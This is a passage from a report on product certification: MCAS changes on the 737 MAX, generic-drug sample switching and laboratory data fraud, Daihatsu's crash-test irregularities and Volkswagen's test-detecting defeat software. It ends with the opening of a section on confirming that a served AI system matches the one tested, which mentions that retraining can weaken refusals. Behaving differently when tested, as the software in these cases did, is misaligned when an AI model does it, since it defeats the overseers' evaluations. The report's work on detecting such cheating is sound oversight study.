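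In flight tests, Boeing's pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly when it was close to stalling at lower speeds. Boeing therefore redesigned MCAS to work at those speeds and raised its limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. Two senior managers approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March 2016. At 11:16, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. The official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the pilot did.

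The original MCAS would rarely act and could not move the stabiliser far, so a malfunction had seemed fairly manageable. Neither was true of the new version. MCAS still relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although in December 2015 a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA had asked whether a single faulty sensor could cause it to malfunction. The version Boeing had built for a military tanker used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the stick. On the 737 MAX, MCAS could act repeatedly, and on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018 it acted more than 20 times.

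The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) compiled a timeline of the Max's certification, starting with Boeing's application in January 2012. *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (AIN, 2020) reported that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA describing the changes to MCAS. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found the same gap in the certification plans and in a preliminary safety assessment, which did not cover the expansion of MCAS to lower speeds.

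AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not, and that the FAA acknowledged poor internal communication. Certification engineers and the staff responsible for approving pilot training told the inspector general that they were "unaware of the revision to MCAS", according to Courthouse News.

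Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the new design "on numerous occasions" and that agency staff had watched it work in flight tests. This may well be true, but it does not answer the main criticism. The engineers assessing the safety of MCAS needed to know what the stronger version would do when the sensor was wrong, and a test pilot would not learn that from watching the system work properly with an accurate sensor.

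In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic". The test took place before the redesign, so even the weaker version had given cause for concern. Boeing cited the finding repeatedly in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

The FAA did not look closely at MCAS until after the first crash. In 2013 Boeing employees had decided to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". The FAA wrote 88 *issue papers* on the 737 MAX, setting out questions it wanted resolved, but none was specifically about MCAS. The international panel believed that if the agency's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have required one. That paper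 would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise the nose. The FAA delegated final approval of MCAS to Boeing late in the process, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported.

After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency, but no "noncompliances". The Department of Transportation OIG also concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But that process had a weakness in how it handled changes made during certification. The rules on changed products compare a new model with an approved one, and when Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016, the system was not yet part of an approved 737. Under FAA guidance issued 19 days before the redesign, changes during certification might require another look at which standards applied, but somebody first had to recognise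 that the change was important.

If the safety assessment had listed its assumptions, including the speed range and the 0.6-degree limit, a change to either could have automatically reopened it. That would not have depended on whether engineers agreed that the redesign was major or whether MCAS was described as part of the speed trim.

### Who classifies the change

In all these systems, the maker is usually the first to judge how important its own change is. This is hard to avoid, because the maker knows the product best and often learns of a change long before the regulator does. But the maker has a reason to choose a milder classification, because a more serious one usually means more work and delay.

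Regulators vary in how strictly they check the way manufacturers classify changes. A drug company can make a Level 1 change and report it up to a year later, so the FDA cannot stop a misclassified change in advance. An aircraft maker proposes whether to classify a change as significant, but the FAA decides. The FAA also publishes tables of changes it has already classified, which leave less to dispute. For AI-enabled devices, the FDA reviews a plan of permitted changes in advance, but the maker must still judge whether each update fits the plan.

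The FAA's power to decide how much retesting a change requires is of limited use if the manufacturer does not point out significant changes. The inspector general's 2021 report found that the agency relied on manufacturers to identify these changes and that Boeing had not identified MCAS as one, according to The Columbian.

Even when a regulator knows about a change, the manufacturer can put pressure on the regulator by building the changed design before it is approved. In late 2018 Boeing decided to stop using copper foil that protected part of the 787's wing from lightning. The House committee found that Boeing built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before seeking or receiving the FAA's approval. The FAA office that supervised Boeing rejected the change on 22 February 2019, citing a greater risk of fuel-tank ignition. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week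 later.

No airline received one of these aircraft before the approval. A senior FAA official said that manufacturers could build whatever they liked at their own financial risk, as long as they did not deliver it without approval. Another official told the committee that he saw the practice as a way to game the system, because Boeing could then argue that a refusal would cost it millions of dollars in scrapped wings.

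### Small changes that add up

Even when a company classifies every change correctly, a long series of small changes can produce a very different product. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* says the rule on newer standards was introduced because successive approved changes had added up to significant differences from the original aircraft.

In deciding whether a change is significant, the FAA considers earlier changes of the same kind. In its example, a company proposes to increase an aircraft's weight by 5 percent after previous increases of 4 and 3 percent. The agency treats this as an increase of about 12 percent. But it counts only the changes made since the company last applied newer standards to the relevant area. If the company had adopted the latest standards along with the first two increases, the third would count as only 5 percent. Restarting the count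 is reasonable if the company reassessed the heavier aircraft at that point, but it means the total does not always reflect how much the aircraft has changed from the original design.

SUPAC measures changes in ingredients against the approved recipe. Suppose a 400 mg tablet is approved with 4 mg of magnesium stearate, a lubricant that stops powder from sticking to the press. A Level 1 change can alter that amount by up to 0.25 percent of the tablet's weight, or 1 mg. If the company increases it to 4.9 mg one year and 5.8 mg the next, each increase is only 0.9 mg, but the second is a Level 2 change because 5.8 mg is 1.8 mg above the approved amount.

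Batch size works similarly. If the original test batch contained 200,000 tablets, the company can increase production to 2 million tablets per batch as a Level 1 change. Increasing it to 1 million and then to 5 million would exceed the limit, even though each step is only a factor of five, because the final batch would be 25 times the size of the original.

The bioequivalence trial, the most demanding test in SUPAC, compares the changed tablet with the one the company made just before the change, not with the one in the original clinical trials. Small losses could therefore accumulate, as they could across the successive versions of bupropion. After three losses of 8 percent each, the tablet would deliver only 78 percent as much drug as the original, which is outside the usual limits. The company could test against a retained sample of the original only until that sample expired, but it could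 compare each result with the original blood levels and add up the differences.

| Rule or test | Starting point for measuring a change |
|---|---|
| SUPAC ingredient limits | The approved target recipe |
| SUPAC batch-size limits | The pilot batch or the batch tested in people |
| SUPAC bioequivalence trial | The version made just before the change |
| Definition of a minor aircraft change | No mention of earlier changes |
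| Section 21.101 on newer aircraft standards | The design when that area last moved to newer standards |
| Change control plan for an AI-enabled device | Whatever the plan specifies |

Changes of different kinds are harder to add together. A tablet might get a new filler, a new factory and a new press within a few months, and no percentage expresses their combined effect. SUPAC tells companies to consult the FDA about several changes made at once or over a short period, but it gives no formula for changes spread over many years.

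The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967. Long before the MAX, the agency had warned about accumulated changes in at least one area, the protection of flight controls from engine fragments. In 1989, fragments from a failed engine cut the hydraulic lines of a DC-10, and 112 people died in the crash landing. In 1997, while assessing an earlier generation of the 737, the FAA told Boeing that new engines or more thrust would require another review of how well the flight controls could survive such a failure.

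The MAX had new engines, and the warning prompted the FAA to review the cable that moves its rudder, as intended. FAA managers offered Boeing an approach that required no design change. In January 2017 an expert panel concluded that this approach did not meet the minimum level of safety, but the managers accepted it anyway, against the advice of at least 18 agency officials.

In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general recommended that the FAA update the changed-product rule to address new technology in old designs and the rule's exceptions. The FAA agreed, but the recommendation was still open in June 2026.

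## Drug approvals obtained with false samples or data

A drug company can win approval dishonestly by sending a competitor's product for testing in place of its own. The company or its contractor can also invent or alter the measurements. Even after an honest trial, the factory can make the medicine differently from the recipe in the application. Paperwork alone rarely reveals these frauds, because the people who cheat also write it. Each fraud needs its own check. For example, a stored sample of the tested tablets can expose a switched product, but can't show whether a laboratory copied its blood results.

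### The generic drug scandal of 1989

In the 1980s at least two American companies, Bolar and Vitarine, won approval for generic versions of Dyazide, a blood-pressure capsule, by having the brand-name drug tested instead of their own. A former FDA official recalls in Lachman Consultants' *With John Dingell's Departure from Congress Maybe It Is Time to Reflect* (2014) that Bolar emptied brand-name capsules into its own shells. The trial therefore compared Dyazide with itself. A trial like this with 24 volunteers and 20 percent within-person variation would pass about 97 percent of the time, however badly Bolar's own drug worked. Dyazide was hard to make, which may be why both companies cheated.

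In 1982 a testing laboratory, Pharmakinetics, wrote to Bolar to question the identity of a product the laboratory had received, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2nd Generic Drug-Switching Case Reported*. Bolar then supplied tablets that appeared legitimate, testing went ahead and the FDA approved the drug. The FDA discovered the letter only when investigating fraud and bribery in the generic drug industry, so Pharmakinetics had evidently not reported its suspicions to the agency.

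Another company, Par, deceived an FDA investigator who asked on 6 July 1989 to examine a sample from the batch used in one of its trials. According to Citeline's *PAR's Generic Version of Maxzide Recalled July 24 Due to Sample Switch*, R. K. Patel handed over a sample from current production instead. John Dingell, chairman of the House subcommittee investigating the scandal, speculated that the real test sample was the brand-name drug in disguise. By September, five firms were publicly suspected of switching samples, but the FDA had confirmed only two cases, according to Pink Sheet's *Superpharm Bio Sample Switch Alleged*.

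Some FDA reviewers had also taken money. Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney* reported that prosecutors charged two industry executives with giving Charles Chang, who headed a branch that reviewed generic applications, $1,000 and $500 on the same day in September 1987. By July 1989 three FDA employees and three company executives faced charges, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Drug Bureau Chief Defends FDA on Payoffs* (1989). Par and its subsidiary Quad pleaded guilty that month. Par's officials admitted paying for faster approval, which was a separate offence from switching samples, but a reviewer who has taken a company's money has less reason to question its data.

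The FDA sought to permanently remove more than two dozen Par and Vitarine drugs from the market and to inspect 20 other leading manufacturers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Seeks Ban on Generic Drugs From 2 Firms*. The two companies had already recalled the drugs. Bolar took longer to withdraw its version of Dyazide. It gave the FDA more false information to keep the drug on sale, according to Pink Sheet's *Bolar's Former R&D Director Finelli Charged with Obstructing FDA Inspection*. Justice Department figures put Bolar's sales of the drug at more than $65 million between February 1988 and April 1989. Bolar withdrew it by early 1990. In February 1991 the company agreed to plead guilty to selling adulterated and mislabelled medicine and obstructing the FDA, and to pay more than $10 million in fines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pharmaceutical Firm to Pay Huge Fines* (1991).

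Congress responded with the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992, which allows the FDA to *debar* people and companies convicted of crimes connected with drug approvals. A debarred company cannot submit generic applications, and a debarred person cannot work for a company that has a drug application. The law adds penalties for fraud without providing a way to detect it.

*Retention samples*, which a laboratory or company keeps from the tested batch, make it easier to detect a switch. Brand-name and generic capsules usually contain different fillers, so finding the brand's fillers in a retained "generic" capsule is strong evidence that the products were switched. Par's deception showed why the manufacturer should not be the only one to hold the sample. US rules now require the laboratory that runs the trial to keep samples of both products for at least five years. If a company sends disguised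 brand-name capsules, the laboratory will keep some of them where the company cannot replace them.

### Laboratories with copied or altered data

Retention samples don't protect against a dishonest laboratory. Many generic drug makers hire contract laboratories to run their bioequivalence trials, and one laboratory may test hundreds of medicines for dozens of companies. When regulators stop trusting a laboratory, they have to reconsider all the medicines it tested.

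| Laboratory | Suspect data | Products affected | Regulators' action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVK Biosciences, Hyderabad | Copied heart tracings | About 1,000 forms and strengths in the EU | About 700 suspended in 2015 |
| Semler, Bangalore | Substituted and manipulated blood samples | FDA published no count | FDA required new trials in 2016 |
| Synapse Labs, Pune | Near-identical blood curves and replaced results | More than 400 medicines in the EU | Most suspended in 2024; FDA required new trials |

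French inspectors found falsified electrocardiograms in all nine GVK studies they examined. The heart tracings appeared to come from one person instead of many volunteers, and the inspectors alleged that at least ten employees were involved, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *GVK is 'respectful' of EMA recommendation and is working with customers* (2015).

GVK BIO called the European action "highly disproportional" and pointed out that the tracings only monitored the volunteers' health and were not essential for showing bioequivalence. The French agency had agreed on both points and had warned against extending its findings to GVK's blood analysis or statistics. But EMA's *GVK Biosciences* (2015) explains that the falsification was systematic, continued for at least five years and involved enough staff to cast doubt on the site's trials in general. Although nobody had shown that GVK's blood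 measurements were false, EMA's position is reasonable. A company has to prove that its product is equivalent, and it can't do that with records from people who may have been willing to invent them.

The evidence against Semler was more direct. FDA inspectors visited its laboratory in September and October 2015 and found that staff had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples, according to FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2016). FDLI's *Communicating with FDA When Data Integrity Issues Arise During Clinical Trials* explains that they did this to make studies meet the bioequivalence criteria. The World Health Organization found manipulation in at least five studies and concluded that it was common practice at Semler, according to Pharmafile's *FDA, WHO criticise integrity of data at contract research firm Semler* (2016). Software vendor Ofni Systems' *Notification to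 Pharmaceutical Companies* adds that the WHO found a spreadsheet on Semler's servers with detailed instructions for manipulating samples.

Inspectors need the raw records, including computer files, instrument readings and the original results of any test that staff repeated, because a final report gives only the numbers the laboratory chose to keep. In one Synapse study, staff rejected valid measurements for several volunteers and substituted results from a repeat analysis. The FDA calculated that the study would have failed with the original numbers.

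A Spanish request led to a European review of Synapse in July 2023. EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2023) reports that only about 35 of the medicines had enough evidence from other sources to stay on the market. The European Commission issued its binding decision on 24 May 2024, but national authorities could postpone the suspension of critical medicines for up to two years, according to EMA's *Synapse* (2024).

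The FDA took a milder approach, leaving the affected generics on sale but changing their rating to "BX", meaning the data are insufficient to show that the generic can replace the brand. Doctors can still prescribe these drugs, but the agency no longer recommends that pharmacists substitute them automatically. The FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024) gave companies with approved generics 30 days to say whether they would repeat the trials elsewhere or withdraw their products. Keeping the drugs on sale avoids shortages, but patients keep taking medicines without valid evidence of equivalence.

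### Screening for results that are too similar

People absorb and break down drugs at different speeds, so their blood concentration curves should differ. Analysts can use a computer to compare every pair of curves in a study and look for pairs that nearly coincide at many time points. In one pair from Synapse, the two concentrations were within 20 percent of each other at 13 of the 15 time points with reliable measurements.

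One matching pair of curves is weak evidence of falsification, because even a small study contains many pairs. Forty volunteers who each take two products produce 80 curves, or 3,160 pairs. If one pair in 1,000 matched by chance, a study with genuine data would contain about three matches. Comparing all the curves from 100 such studies would involve about 32 million pairs and produce about 32,000 chance matches. Analysts therefore need to know how often curves match in trustworthy studies and to look for patterns that chance doesn't explain.

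The FDA found suspiciously similar test results at Raptim Research in Navi Mumbai, the most recent laboratory on its public list. Raptim tested how skin medicines pass through human skin, dividing each donor's sample into 20 pieces. Pieces from the same donor gave widely varying curves, as expected. But eight donors in one study had several curves nearly identical to those of donors in another study. Raptim had run the two studies about a month apart for different companies. Skin from different people is unlikely to behave more alike than pieces of one person's skin, and the FDA suspected that Raptim had reused or reanalysed skin samples whose results it already knew.

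Raptim replied that an outside auditor had found no evidence of reuse in its records. The FDA answered that it would not expect a laboratory to document the steps of a falsification. Both Raptim and Synapse recalculated some studies without the suspicious curves and showed that the studies still passed. This is a poor defence, because if staff copied some curves, nobody can assume the rest are genuine.

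Analysts can also look for results that change suddenly during a trial. Synapse gave an iron product to four groups of healthy volunteers a few days apart. In the first three groups, the ratios of total exposure, generic to brand, were 1.18, 1.36 and 1.22. Together, those groups would have failed, with a confidence interval reaching 1.34. In the fourth group the ratio dropped to 0.83, and the combined study passed. The FDA calculated that differences that large between groups would arise by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 studies. The calculation does not establish what caused the differences, but Synapse had no adequate explanation for them.

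Screening takes little work once a regulator has the data, but the regulator can be slow to act on what it finds. FDA inspectors visited Raptim in April 2023, but the agency did not reject Raptim's laboratory skin studies until March 2025 (FDA, 2025). It decided to judge Raptim's trials in people case by case. As of September 2026, FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* listed no newer case. The agency has also asked drug companies to do their own screening. In Citeline's *US FDA's Cavazzoni To Manufacturers*, the head of its drug centre advised them to look for blood curves that are "too similar". A company that has paid for a trial has little reason to look for faults in a favourable result, unless it expects the regulator to find them later.

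### Ranbaxy and the factory's records

A company can run an honest trial and then sell a different product from the one it tested. It might use a cheaper ingredient, as PIP did in its breast implants, or skip a step in the approved recipe. The Indian company Ranbaxy is the best-known case of a generic maker that could not show that the products from its factories met the approved standards. However, its guilty plea did not include a charge of changing a recipe.

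On 13 May 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. The charges covered selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud, failing to report that drugs did not meet their specifications, and lying to the government (Eban, 2013, *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'*). The company paid a criminal fine of $130 million and forfeited $20 million (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*). It paid another $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, 2013, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*).

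Ranbaxy made the adulterated batches, which included an acne drug, an epilepsy drug and an antibiotic, at its Paonta Sahib factory in 2005 and 2006. FDA inspectors found incomplete testing records and an inadequate stability programme there and at the Dewas factory, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Manufacturing Adulterated Drugs* (2013). Ranbaxy admitted making false statements to the FDA about stability tests in 2006 and 2007, according to IndustryWeek's *US Fines Indian Drug Giant Ranbaxy $500 Million*. A company that reports a stability test it did not run on time has no evidence that its tablets will last until their expiry date.

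The FDA's main safeguard against such fraud before sales begin is the *pre-approval inspection*, in which inspectors compare a factory's equipment, process and records with the application. They can ask for the original test results and check whether the factory could have made the trial batch as described. But the inspection lasts only a few days, and a factory can change its practices afterwards, so the FDA also needs later inspections and whistleblowers. Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy executive, received about $48.6 million of the company's settlement as a whistleblower.

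Enforcement took years even after inspectors had found problems. FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists a June 2006 warning letter about Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib factory, but the agency did not block imports from that factory and the one in Dewas until September 2008. It later barred two more Ranbaxy factories from supplying the US market, Mohali in 2013 and Toansa in 2014.

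### How many of the medicines were bad

A drug may work even if its maker submitted false data. Officials said that Bolar's generic version of Mellaril, a psychiatric drug, was safe and effective, even though they suspected that the company had at first sent the brand-name drug for testing. Bolar later submitted its own product, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Reportedly Probing Drug Switch in New Generics Inquiry*. The FDA said it could not tell whether Bolar's version of the antibiotic Macrodantin was equivalent to the brand-name drug, and asked for a recall.

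EMA found no evidence of harm or lack of effect from the medicines that GVK and Synapse had tested. The FDA reported no serious safety signals for those tested by Semler, Synapse or Raptim. This is only mildly reassuring, because few patients or doctors report a medicine that works slightly less well, as the complaints about Budeprion showed. None of these announcements gives the share of products that failed when retested, and the regulators published them before most of the new trials could have been run.

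The share of products approved on false data that would fail an honest trial probably depends on why somebody cheated. Suppose one in five generics overall would fail. If GVK's staff copied heart tracings only to save work, about 140 of the 700 suspended products would fail. If a laboratory alters results only when a trial is going badly, the share should be much higher, although some good products also fail small trials by chance.

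Repeat trials won't settle the question either, because companies can withdraw a product instead of retesting it, and those with the weakest products have the most reason to do so. Regulators would get a fairer estimate by buying randomly chosen medicines from pharmacies and having them tested independently. Chemists could check how much active ingredient the tablets contain and how fast they dissolve, and a new trial in volunteers could measure the blood levels that doubtful products produce.

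Ranbaxy's case includes direct evidence of defective drugs. According to *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*, the company kept distributing an acne drug for 13 months after it failed stability testing, and waited several months to recall an epilepsy drug that broke down too quickly.

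## Cars prepared or programmed to pass their tests

A carmaker can cheat an approval test by altering the car it sends to the laboratory. An inspector can discover this by comparing that car with the ones customers receive. A carmaker can also sell cars with software that detects a test and changes how the car behaves during it. The test car and the cars on sale are then identical, so they pass every conformity check.

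### Daihatsu's crash-test cars

In April 2023 Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, admitted altering the front doors of cars for side-impact tests. Staff had cut notches into the back of the plastic door trim so that it would break without leaving sharp edges, according to the summary report of an independent committee (2023) that the company appointed. The trim in the cars on sale had no notches. Daihatsu (2023) had by then sold 88,123 of the affected cars, mostly the Toyota Yaris Ativ. The company said the cars met the rules when it repeated the tests in-house with the proper parts.

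The committee also found that staff had set off airbags with a timer. In a real side impact, a sensor has to detect the crash and a control unit has to fire the airbag within a few thousandths of a second. Daihatsu had not finished developing the control unit when it tested the Move in 2014 and the Cast in 2015, so staff used a timer instead. Such a test can show that an airbag protects a passenger if it inflates at the right moment, but not that the airbag in a customer's car will inflate at that moment.

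Only 28 of the 174 irregularities the committee counted involved altered cars or equipment. Most of the others were false entries in test records.

| What staff did | Irregularities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altered a car or test equipment | 28 | Timers set off the airbags |
| Put false information in a test record | 143 | Staff reported a passenger-seat result as the driver's |
| Invented, reused or changed measurements | 3 | Staff replaced data from an official crash test with data from a rehearsal |

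The oldest case of irregularities in Daihatsu's certification applications dated from 1989, and the number of cases rose from 2014. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) puts the number of affected models at 64, including discontinued ones and cars sold under other brands. On 20 December 2023 Daihatsu suspended shipments of every model it was making, in Japan and abroad.

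Some of the false entries hid tests that were harder than the rules required. In one pedestrian-protection test, the dummy parts struck the car at a speed above the permitted range. The car still passed, and staff recorded a lower speed to avoid explaining the real one. Their engineering judgement was probably right, but an examiner reading the false record can't tell this case from one where the judgement was wrong.

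The committee blamed Daihatsu's executives more than the staff who cheated. The company took pride in developing cars quickly and left no time in the schedule for a failed test. Crash tests also destroy the cars, and the company gave its testers few of them in order to save money. From 2013, one department ran many of the crash tests, wrote the reports and prepared the records for the authorities, so nobody outside it was likely to notice a discrepancy. The committee found no sign that senior managers had ordered the cheating.

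Managers had, however, discussed whether the test cars matched the production cars. Daihatsu built its certification prototypes before the design was final, and in 2019 and 2020 two departments warned that including every later design change would require a longer schedule. The company's top executives attended the meeting that considered the warning. Daihatsu decided to include only changes to parts that affected performance, and added two weeks to the schedule. It therefore had to judge correctly which parts those were, and might not have recognised that door trim could affect safety until the trim broke.

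### What the retests found

Japan's transport ministry inspected Daihatsu's headquarters and counted 156 irregularities in 46 models for the Japanese market. Daihatsu had reported 142 of them, and the inspectors found the other 14, including nine improperly altered test cars. In January 2024 the ministry revoked the type approval of three small trucks because of the timed airbags, as the Japanese news agency 時事通信 reports in *ダイハツの型式指定取り消し 認証不正、トラック3車種* (2024). Japan had revoked approvals in this way only twice before.

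The ministry then checked 45 of the models, leaving out one still in development. In its final results, published in June 2024, 42 met the standards. The other three, all trucks, failed because they could leak fuel after a rear impact, and the ministry told Daihatsu to recall them. The three trucks share one design, sold as the Daihatsu Gran Max, Toyota Town Ace and Mazda Bongo, so the failure rate is lower when counted by design than by model.

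These results are good news for the owners, but they don't show that the cheating was harmless, because nobody could tell which cars were safe until the ministry had finished. Daihatsu had carried out its own review in December 2023 and told the ministry that 141 of its 142 irregularities had no effect on compliance. It was unsure only about the doors of the Cast and its Toyota twin, which might not unlock after a side impact. The review did not identify the trucks' fuel leak, either because Daihatsu missed the fault or because the fault was unrelated to the irregularities the review covered.

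Toyota Industries, another Toyota group company, had worse results. It had rewritten control software and replaced engine parts partway through durability tests of industrial engines. In December 2024, a panel of experts reported to the ministry that three of the company's five engines with irregular emissions tests broke the safety or environmental standards.

### Irregularities at other Japanese makers

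The ministry ordered 85 vehicle and component makers to look for similar problems. By the end of May 2024 five had reported some:

- **Toyota** reported seven models. In one crash test it had used a timer to set off the airbags, as Daihatsu had.
- **Honda** reported 22, with false entries in noise-test records.
- **Mazda** reported five. It had rewritten engine control software for a power test.
- **Yamaha** reported three, having run noise tests under the wrong conditions.
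- **Suzuki** reported one, with false entries in a brake-test record.

Toyota missed half of its affected models in its own search, and ministry inspectors found the other seven in June and July. In one case, Toyota had tested a steering wheel of a different specification and replaced the photograph in the record with one of the correct wheel. Inspectors found no further cases at the other four companies.

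### Volkswagen's diesel software

Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. US law prohibits such software as a *defeat device*, a feature that makes a product behave differently during testing.

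The US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of 18 September 2015 listed signals that Volkswagen's software used to detect a test, including the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory, the car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds, so the wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves. On a real road, that combination almost never lasts long.

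In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the ICCT, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on American roads. The tests were not designed to detect cheating, but they led to the investigation of Volkswagen. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could be clean on the road. The two Volkswagens used different methods of cleaning their exhaust, and DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that emissions were too high with both, so a single faulty component was an unlikely explanation.

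Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars, found that emissions were still too high and kept asking why. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

The first notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015). Models with larger engines brought the American total to about 590,000, and Volkswagen said that some 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2016 it agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States on buying back or repairing cars, compensating owners and reducing pollution. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil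 penalties.

### Why the road exposed what the laboratory could not

Testing more cars in the laboratory would not have revealed the problem. If inspectors had applied the 59-unit sampling plan described earlier to Volkswagens in the official test, all 59 could have passed. The inspectors would then have concluded that few of the cars were bad, even though every one of them would have failed on the road. Random sampling protects against differences between cars, but here each car behaved differently in the test than on the road.

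Laboratories test cars under nearly the same conditions so that the results are comparable, but this also lets software recognise the test. On the road, the steering wheel moves, the speed varies with traffic and trips have no standard length, so the software did not turn the emissions controls fully on. A maker could program a car to keep them fully on whenever the software could not tell whether the car was being tested, but the car would then pollute less during much of its ordinary driving, and the maker would gain less from cheating.

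Road tests are much less precise than laboratory tests, because traffic, hills and weather all affect emissions. These conditions might account for a result 10 percent over the limit, but they could not plausibly explain one diesel car emitting 35 times the limit while another stayed within it.

### Making a test harder to anticipate

The EU made on-road emissions tests part of type approval from September 2017. At first a new diesel could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. The EU later reduced the multiple to 1.43, or about 114 milligrams, which still allows for some error in the portable instruments. A car that exceeded the laboratory limit by as much as the Volkswagens did would clearly fail, but one slightly over it might pass. Japan's transport ministry also measures the emissions of approved diesel cars on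 a test track and on public roads.

Software might also recognise a road test, because the instruments add weight and usually hang from the back of the car, and the rules specify how much of the trip must be in town and on motorways. Testers can make this harder by changing the conditions without warning. Within days of its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its own tests, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015).

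Testers can look for software that recognises the official test by changing one of the test's conditions. Suppose a diesel car emits 60 milligrams per kilometre in the official test, which starts with a cold engine. Testers then repeat the same pattern of speeds with a warm engine. Emissions should fall, because catalysts generally work better when warm. If they rise to 400 milligrams instead, the testers have reason to ask the maker for an explanation, even if they don't know which signal the software uses.

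Factory visits also work better when they are unannounced. After a 2017 scandal over unqualified workers doing final inspections, Japanese officials learned that companies had ordered those workers off the line on days when the ministry visited. The ministry then began to visit without notice.

Regulators can also require manufacturers to disclose every strategy that changes the emission controls under particular conditions. The EU introduced a detailed requirement in 2016. The United States already had one, but Volkswagen left its software out of its applications. Such a requirement won't expose a manufacturer determined to lie, but engineers can use the disclosures to decide which conditions to test, and failing to disclose a strategy becomes a violation in itself.

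Choosing the test car independently makes it harder for the maker to prepare one specially. The Japanese panel proposed that the government take cars from production lines and test them against the safety and environmental standards, more often at companies with weak internal controls. Buying the car from a dealer is safer still, because the maker cannot prepare it after learning who will test it.

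| Check | Could it reveal the notched door trim? | Could it reveal Volkswagen's software? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the test car with its drawings | Yes, if inspectors look behind the trim | No, if the drawings omit the test mode |
| Repeating the official test on a car from a dealer | Yes, if ordinary trim breaks dangerously | No |
| Changing the laboratory conditions | Probably not | Yes, if the software no longer recognises the test |
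| Measuring emissions on the road | No | Yes |

### Controls that makers defend as engine protection

A car can perform better in a test than on the road without detecting that it is being tested. Many diesels reduce nitrogen oxides by sending part of the exhaust back into the engine, which lowers the combustion temperature. Some makers programmed their cars to do this fully only within a range of outside temperatures, known as a *thermal window*. If the window includes the laboratory temperature, the car emits little nitrogen oxide in the test but often emits more in winter.

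Carmakers argue that recirculating exhaust in cold air leaves deposits that clog valves and can damage the engine. EU law bans defeat devices but allows those needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and to keep the car safe to drive. However, nearly every emission control causes some wear, so a broad reading of this exception would leave few defeat devices banned.

In December 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the engine-protection exception to the ban on defeat devices covers only sudden, immediate damage that creates a specific danger while someone is driving, not clogging or ageing of the engine. In July 2022 it considered Volkswagens that recirculated exhaust fully only between 15 and 33 °C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Volkswagen had introduced these limits in the update meant to remove its test-recognition software, and the German authority had approved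 the update.

The court held that a device of this kind could be lawful only if no other technical solution had been available when the maker designed the car. Even then, the exception did not cover a device that would operate for most of the year in normal European driving. In much of Europe the temperature is below 15 °C for more than half the year, so a window like Volkswagen's is unlikely to be lawful. A control that acts only in severe frost could still be lawful, if the maker can prove the danger. In March 2023 the court added that people who buy a car with an unlawful defeat device must be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer if the device has caused them damage.

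## Identifying the AI system that was tested and the one that is served

Like an avionics maker, an AI developer can give customers an exact copy of what it tested. But a model's weights are only part of what produces an answer, so two services can run the same weights and behave quite differently. A customer who sends a question over the internet can't see what the service is running.

### What a configuration record would list

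An inspector uses an aircraft's type design to determine what to compare. A similar record for an AI system would need to cover at least eight items.

| Item | What it does | How a change could undermine a test result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Largely determine how the model responds | Further training weakens its refusals |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into *tokens*, the word fragments a model reads and writes | The wrong version garbles the input |
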